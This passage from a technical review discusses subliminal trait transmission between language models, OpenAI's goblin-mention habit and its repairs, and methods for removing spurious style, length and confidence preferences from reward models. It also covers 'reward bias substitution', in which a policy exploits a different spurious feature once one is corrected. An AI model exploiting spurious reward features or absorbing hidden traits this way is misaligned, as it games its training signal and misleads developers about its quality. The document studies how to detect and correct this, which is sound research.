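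Transmission also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its responses to the test questions. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 50.4% of responses with Qwen's usual system prompt but 12.9% with an empty one. A developer who trains all of a model's weights and whose users write many different prompts should therefore expect less transmission than in the original experiment.

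Ordinary language may carry traits between models better than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains in which each student became the next teacher. When the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones. Successive releases trained on their predecessors' responses form a similar chain, but most of these experiments give the teacher its trait by prompting it or steering its internal activations, not by training it.

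A student model may not learn the same trait its teacher displayed. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, which a test for the original trait would miss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite, compared with 9% for students of owl-loving teachers. But the students of owl-hating teachers gave "owl" a higher log-probability than the base model did. A log-ratio between such a student and its base would therefore reward the word, even though the student never named the owl as its favourite.

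Nobody has shown that subliminal learning contributed to the goblin habit in OpenAI's models. The words appeared openly in the fine-tuning data, so ordinary imitation is enough to explain it. The subliminal learning experiments are more relevant to whether a model could still pick up traits from the responses after those words were deleted.

### What the repairs could reach

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins dropped. If Nerdy's users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins mentioned at the average rate for those personalities, mentions per response would have fallen by about two thirds. Retiring Nerdy took effect immediately because it required no training, but for the same reason it did not change the model's underlying tendency to mention goblins.

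For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures, so it could no longer strengthen the habit. This can't undo what a finished model has learned. A new model could also still learn the habit by imitation, so OpenAI filtered out training examples that contained creature words.

A word filter works well on a habit that consists of particular words, but applying one takes some judgement, since removing every mention of frogs would also remove answers about biology. The filter would not catch a sentence pattern or tone that the same responses shared. If subliminal transmission occurs under OpenAI's training conditions, some of the tendency could also survive in examples that mention no creatures.

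Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees noticed goblins while testing it in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the system prompt. The programmer Willison (2026) published its wording, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction works only where Codex supplies it, and LMArena, which did not use it, still recorded mentions of the creatures. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction.

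The instruction left GPT-5.5's weights unchanged, so PC Gamer's description of it as a band-aid that leaves the root cause alone is fair for that model. For later models, OpenAI addressed the likely causes by changing the reward and the data. Its account includes no measurements from a model trained with both changes, so readers can't tell from it whether the changes were enough.

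## Can the incidental part of a reward be removed without losing the rest?

A developer can try to remove an incidental preference by changing the training data, editing the finished reward model or adding a penalty to the objective. If the reward is a log-ratio, the developer can also compare the tuned model with a different checkpoint. Many of these methods reduce a reward's measured dependence on length or bold type. It is harder to show that the useful part of the reward remains and that the policy doesn't exploit some other feature instead.

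### Changing the preference data

If bold type always accompanies accuracy in a dataset, counterfactual data can separate the two. For each pair, the developer adds a copy in which the accurate response is plain and the inaccurate one is bold, and still labels the accurate response as preferred. Accuracy still predicts every label, but bold type now predicts only half of them, so a bonus for bold type no longer lowers the loss.

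The rewriting has to treat both responses alike, because if a language model rewrites only the rejected responses, its own verbal habits will mark them as rejected. Counterfactual pairs correct only for features that somebody has listed.

The RRM method doesn't need a list of surface features. As Lamparth and colleagues describe it, RRM pairs each prompt with responses written for other prompts and labels the pairs by the rule that a response written for another prompt loses. A well-formatted answer to the wrong question therefore loses to a plain answer to the right one. The guarantee that this removes the influence of surface features depends on both the rule and an assumed causal structure.

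*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on five existing reward models. Average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong response, rose from 52.5% to 54.5% with rewritten pairs and to 56.7% with RRM. Both were baselines for the paper's own method, so a developer who concentrated on the data might see larger gains.

*Patterning in Practice* keeps the original pairs and changes how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues first train a reward model, then sample many slightly different versions of its weights. Across these versions, they calculate for each training pair

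susceptibility = −Cov(loss on a set of test questions, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would raise the loss on the test questions. The researchers choose weights that should make the model worse on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and better on its hard ones, then retrain on the reweighted data.

Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones. A reward model that ignored style would score about equally on both, so the fall isn't necessarily a loss. The normal comparisons, which pair responses in the same style, are a better test of whether the rest of the reward remained intact. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on these and by 1.4 on RewardBench 2.

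The new model did much worse on harmless requests that sound alarming. Because the method attaches a weight to each training pair, the researchers could trace most of this side effect to a small class of pairs and confirm this with an ablation. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, gave a smaller gain on hard comparisons (10.2 points) and a larger loss on RewardBench 2 (4.3 points).

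### Editing the reward model

#### Null-space projection

Retraining is expensive, and a developer may have only the finished reward model. Fein and colleagues edit the list of numbers, h, that represents a response just before the scoring head. To find the direction that corresponds to length, they collect long and short versions of the same correct answers, subtract the average h of the short versions from that of the long ones, and scale the result to length 1. With this direction as p, the edit is

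h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the response lies along the direction. With α = 1, the edit completely removes the component along that direction. To remove several features, the researchers first make the features' directions perpendicular.

Suppose h has two numbers, the first along the length direction and the second covering everything else, and the scoring head computes 0.5 times the first plus the second. A padded response with h = (3, 2) scores 3.5, and a concise one with h = (1, 2.5) scores 3.0. After the edit sets the first number to zero, they score 2.0 and 2.5, so the concise response ranks higher.

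For a linear scoring head with weights w, the edit is the same as replacing w with w − α(w · p)p. This one change corrects the score of every response, but it also removes anything useful along p.

The correction for length reduced the gap between concise and padded mathematics solutions, whether a reward model favoured or penalised padding. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa model. For the Llama-based Skywork model, which penalised padding, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

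The correction for hedging raised the scores of hedged answers, and it also left every reward model scoring direct answers higher on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions it had ranked wrongly. A sensible penalty for hedging should vary in this way.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% before any edit to 69.3% with the corrections for length, position and hedging combined. The researchers' statistical test rules out a loss of more than 5 points. That margin is wide, since the first and fifth models on the leaderboard are about 5 points apart.

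The test with confidence labels shows that removing too much does harm. The researchers estimated directions for the three labels and removed them at different strengths. The table shows how this changed the correlation between a reward model's preferred label and its ability to answer the question.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
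| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Complete removal more than doubled the correlation for the Skywork model built from Qwen3 8B, but it eliminated most of the correlation for the two Llama models. In those models, the confidence directions carried real information as well as bias. The best strength of removal differs between models, so a developer needs questions with known answers to choose it.

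The edit failed for some preferences. Fein and colleagues could not make reward models agree less with users' wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with correct ones or causing other unwanted effects. They also expect that editing a single direction would not remove a preference for one language model's style, because that preference is mixed with content and varies with the prompt.

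#### Suppressing markdown features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes more narrowly inside the network. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with markdown and one without. Using a sparse autoencoder, they picked the ten features that markdown activated most strongly and consistently, set them to zero, and rebuilt the reward model's internal state from the remaining features.

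Across six Llama-based reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on hard comparisons but fell by 5.1 points on easy ones and 1.0 point on normal ones. Most of the candidate features were in the first few layers, and one responded to the two asterisks that mark bold type.

Rebuilding the state of a single early layer changed rewards by an average of 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer, even when nothing was removed. Some of the method's effect may therefore come from imperfect reconstruction.

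Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between markdown and plain responses from the internal state, without an autoencoder. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing. They conclude that formatting and content are too entangled for direct subtraction. But this method subtracts the same amount from every response, even a plain one, whereas null-space projection removes only as much as each response contains. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that every method without an autoencoder fails.

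The features also partly transfer between reward models. When the researchers applied features found in a Skywork model to one from the Tülu 3 project, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard comparisons but fell from 73.8% to 63.4% on normal ones. This would be the method's best result if judged on hard comparisons alone.

#### Causal correction at inference

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, ask what a reward would be if two responses did not differ in certain surface features. Their method, CIRM, looks for individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or overlap with the prompt's words. It then fixes these neurons at their median values, m*, for every response. The corrected comparison is

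r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two responses with their prompt. In causal terms, this estimates the effect of a response that does not pass through the chosen neurons. It removes only the incidental part if those neurons carry nothing else.

The effect on benchmarks was small. On RewardBench pairs whose better response is the shorter one, accuracy rose by 0.1 points for each of the two reward models tested. One explanation is that the method changed very little. It fixed about 21,000 of 1.2 million neurons in GRM, a small Gemma-based model, and about 1,900 of 2.2 million in FsfairX.

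### Penalising length

The simplest correction subtracts a length penalty from the reward and leaves the reward model unchanged. Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with a penalty of 0.001 per character, which lowers the reward by one point for every 1,000 extra characters. They also tested a regression method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench before and after each correction.

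| Correction | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted data (Wang and colleagues) | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| SteerRM | Average of six | 88.1% → 83.0% | 74.2% → 73.1% | 46.2% → 53.5% |
| CIRM | GRM | 86.7% → 86.2% | 71.5% → 71.9% | 45.7% → 47.6% |
| CIRM | FsfairX | 88.4% → 89.0% | 75.7% → 75.7% | 49.8% → 49.0% |
| Length penalty | GRM | 86.7% → 84.0% | 71.5% → 71.6% | 45.7% → 51.3% |
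| Length penalty | FsfairX | 88.4% → 82.4% | 75.7% → 77.1% | 49.8% → 59.6% |
| Length regression | GRM | 86.7% → 69.5% | 71.5% → 70.2% | 45.7% → 67.0% |
| Length regression | FsfairX | 88.4% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 74.1% | 49.8% → 80.1% |

After length regression, style had almost no effect on GRM's accuracy, which was between 67% and 70% on all three groups. The same procedure turned FsfairX's preference for elaborate responses into a strong preference for plain ones. The crude length penalty worked better on FsfairX by this measure because it narrowed the gap between easy and hard comparisons without reversing it.

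Shinoda and colleagues then used the corrected rewards to label preference pairs and trained Llama 3 8B on them with DPO. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, with and without the benchmark's adjustment for length.

| Source of labels | Raw win rate | Adjusted for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 47.5% | 37.5% | 2,193 |
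| GRM with CIRM | 50.1% | 41.9% | 2,201 |
| GRM with length penalty | 40.2% | 44.5% | 1,571 |
| FsfairX | 49.7% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 51.2% | 39.5% | 2,345 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 46.9% | 44.0% | 1,881 |

CIRM improved both win rates but barely changed the length of the answers. The length penalty shortened them by a fifth or more and gave the highest adjusted win rates, but it lowered the raw ones. Developers would prefer the penalty if they regard the extra length as padding, and CIRM if they regard it as coverage. Neither win rate measures changes in other features of the answers, such as hedging.

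DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a length penalty, but R-DPO builds the penalty into its loss. Lamparth and colleagues note that, if training reached the ideal optimum, it would produce the best policy for the implicit reward minus a penalty proportional to length.

### Choosing a different reference for a log-ratio

A log-ratio can also lose a style preference through subtraction. Let π_style be a checkpoint that a developer has tuned from the base model for presentation only. Adding and subtracting log π_style splits the reward in two:

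log(π_tuned / π_base) = log(π_tuned / π_style) + log(π_style / π_base)

Using π_style as the reference instead of π_base drops the second term. The table applies this to the earlier example of the bold marker and the word "consent", assuming π_style has learned the formatting perfectly and nothing else.

| Token | Base | Style | Tuned | log(tuned/base) | log(tuned/style) | log(style/base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
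| Bold marker | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.69 | 0 | 3.69 |
| "Consent" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

The equation holds for any checkpoint, so it doesn't guarantee that the second term contains only style. If π_style gives the marker a probability of 0.25, a bonus of 0.47 for bold type remains. If it gives the marker 0.60, the new reward penalises bold type by 0.41. If training π_style also raises the probability of "consent" to 0.25, the reward for that word falls from 0.41 to 0.18.

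A reference model also appears in the KL penalty, and changing it there has a different effect. With π_style in both places and β = 1, the best policy is π_style multiplied by π_tuned/π_style, which equals π_tuned and so keeps all its formatting. To leave the formatting out, the developer has to keep π_base in the penalty. The best policy is then proportional to π_base · π_tuned / π_style. If each choice is simplified to yes or no, this policy opens bold type 1% of the time and writes "consent" 30% of the time.

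Using π_style in both places still helps when a developer multiplies the log-ratio to push a student beyond its teacher. With a factor of 1.5, bold type stays at 40% instead of rising to 84%, while "consent" still reaches 36%.

#### Why a checkpoint without values is hard to make

One way to train π_style is to have a program add headings and bold type to the base model's own answers, then train a copy of the base model on the result. The content would come from the base model. But bold type marks what matters in an answer, so placing it requires judgment. A language model could place it more sensibly than a program, but the copy might then learn that model's other habits too.

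Stock phrases are even harder to separate from the rest of the reward. Kazei's experiments suggest that a refusal's opening words can lead to a refusal, so a copy trained to use such openings might refuse more often. Using that copy as the reference would then remove the reward for the phrase and also part of the reward for refusing harmful requests. Hedges raise the same problem, because a model that learns to write "probably" in the right places has also learned something about its own accuracy.

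Developers already use rough approximations. DPO's usual reference is the SFT checkpoint, which writes like an assistant but has also learned an assistant's values. Such a reference doesn't remove all the style either, as the added lists and headings in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* show.

A developer could also compare two checkpoints with opposed values and the same style, by training one copy of a model on responses that respect a friend's privacy and another on responses that don't, with the same layout and tone in both sets. If both copies give the bold marker a probability of 0.40, the marker adds nothing to their log-ratio. If they give "consent" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, the word adds 1.10, more than it added before.

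Reversing the labels of ordinary preference pairs would not produce such checkpoints. It reversed the effect on sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiment, but it also reverses any preference for the chosen writer's style. A log-ratio between the two resulting models would exaggerate that style instead of cancelling it.

### When one bias replaces another

All of these corrections change a reward, and a policy trained on the new reward may behave differently in ways that nobody targeted. Lamparth and colleagues call one such outcome reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using the Llama-based Skywork reward model and a length penalty:

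new reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

Training used penalty strengths of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each. The table compares the runs without a penalty (λ = 0) with those under the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
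| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the damage. The model's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

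Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Dropping hedges shortens an answer, which the length penalty rewards, and also tends to raise its score from the reward model. But the penalty alone favours dropping hedges, and shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. Training with the penalty but no reward model would show how much of the change depends on the reward model.

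The penalty was also large relative to the bias it was meant to correct. Among responses to the same prompt, this reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length. Yet with λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens adds 2.7 points to the reward, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives a response a 94% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do this kind of harm, but not that a carefully sized one would.

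#### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effect of a correction by comparing the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected one. They check whether the true reward rose or fell, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
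| Stays the same | Silent non-operation | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the GRPO experiment as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true reward. Another problem, audit-distribution sensitivity, occurs when the class depends on which data the developer used to estimate the correction. For example, a correction estimated from human votes might succeed where one estimated from a judge's verdicts fails.

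The definition counts any change in another feature as contamination, even a decrease. If flattery was on the list of spurious features and cutting length also reduced it, the result would count as contaminated, even though most developers would welcome the reduction.

#### Why fixed test data cannot tell the outcomes apart

Benchmarks score a reward model on responses collected beforehand. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably separate successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even with the true reward of every response. Their proof uses an artificial case in which a response consists of three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and quality.

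1. The true reward is quality. The original reward model scores length + confidence + quality, and the correction subtracts length.
2. In the test data, the three numbers are independent and follow a standard normal distribution.
3. The reference model also writes normally distributed responses, but there length may be correlated with confidence or quality.
4. For a reward that is a weighted sum of the three numbers, the best policy under the KL penalty has the same distribution as the reference model with a shifted average. Removing length from the reward changes average confidence by −(correlation of length and confidence)/β, and average quality by −(correlation of length and quality)/β.

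The table gives four reference models with β = 1.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same test data, reward model and correction, so every score computed from these is the same. The outcomes differ only because the reference models differ, so adding more questions or features to the benchmark would not help.

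The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. It also doesn't rule out estimating what the best policy would do when the test responses come from the reference model and β is known. A developer can then make the estimate by weighting each response by exp(reward/β), though it becomes unreliable when the best policy often produces responses that the reference model rarely produces.

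A correction often changes the spread of the scores, which acts like a change in β, and ranking tests don't detect this either. Lamparth and colleagues also cite *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

#### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published methods for reducing such biases. For five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. For another 12, researchers tested the trained policy or the responses it selected and reported an improvement, but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. For the remaining 13, they did not measure the change in true reward on a policy's responses. Researchers did not measure the policy's confidence for any of the 30, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

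The methods may have worked, but the published evidence isn't enough to distinguish a clean success from a contaminated one or, in many cases, to rule out harm.

The evidence for two of the five methods comes from the researchers' own re-tests. One of these methods, length regression, reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models when the researchers pooled all AlpacaEval prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models ended with a negative correlation, and for three of them it was stronger than before.

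The other was null-space projection, which two of the same researchers had developed with Fein as lead author. It still improved results for four of the five reward models.

### Testing the newly trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the policy that a corrected reward produces:

1. Start from one reference model. Train it briefly with the original reward and with the corrected one, or use each reward to select the best of many responses.
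2. On the new responses, measure correctness and at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction.
4. Repeat the test with a second reference model of different origin.
5. If the true reward falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves on the original reward, the correction was too strong. If none does, it removed something useful.

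They prove that the true reward and the other features, measured on the two policies, are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly because those quantities define the classes, but the quantities are difficult to measure.

No one can observe the true reward of open-ended answers, so a developer has to rely on a stand-in, such as factual accuracy or a judge. The judge must not share the biases of the reward under test. The developer also chooses which features to list as spurious, and a policy can still exploit one that isn't listed. Averages can hide changes too, for example if a policy becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones.

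The test also takes much more compute than a benchmark. Two rewards, two reference models and four runs of each combination require 16 training runs, and testing weaker versions of the correction would add more. Best-of-N selection takes less compute because it doesn't train the model, but it can only choose among responses the model already writes. A habit found in one response in 10,000 would appear in fewer than 1% of groups of 64, but reinforcement learning could gradually make it common.

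#### What the reported gains are worth

Fein and colleagues' results with best-of-N selection meet part of this standard. They used each reward model to choose among 64 solutions to each school mathematics problem. The length correction reduced the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models.

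The mathematics gain is small, but it is measured in correct answers, so a change in style alone can't produce it. If confidence also changed, the correction would have had a side effect, but a developer who only needs correct solutions could still use it. The AlpacaEval gain is less certain because it depends on a judge's preferences and is adjusted only for length.

Liu and colleagues' BIASREDUCER comes closer to the recommended test. It changes the scoring head with nearly the same formula as null-space projection, but first identifies the features that most affect rewards on a new dataset and corrects those. It raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and 18.0 points on human votes in which style conflicted with the preferred answer.

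The researchers then used one corrected reward model for both best-of-N selection and GRPO, with two different policies. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses less verbose and less sycophantic than those produced with the original reward, and of similar quality. This is evidence that a correction can reduce two biases at once in a trained policy. But the judge did not score confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty. A lower sycophancy score also doesn't show whether the policy still agreed with users who were right, a case that Fein and colleagues' correction handled poorly.
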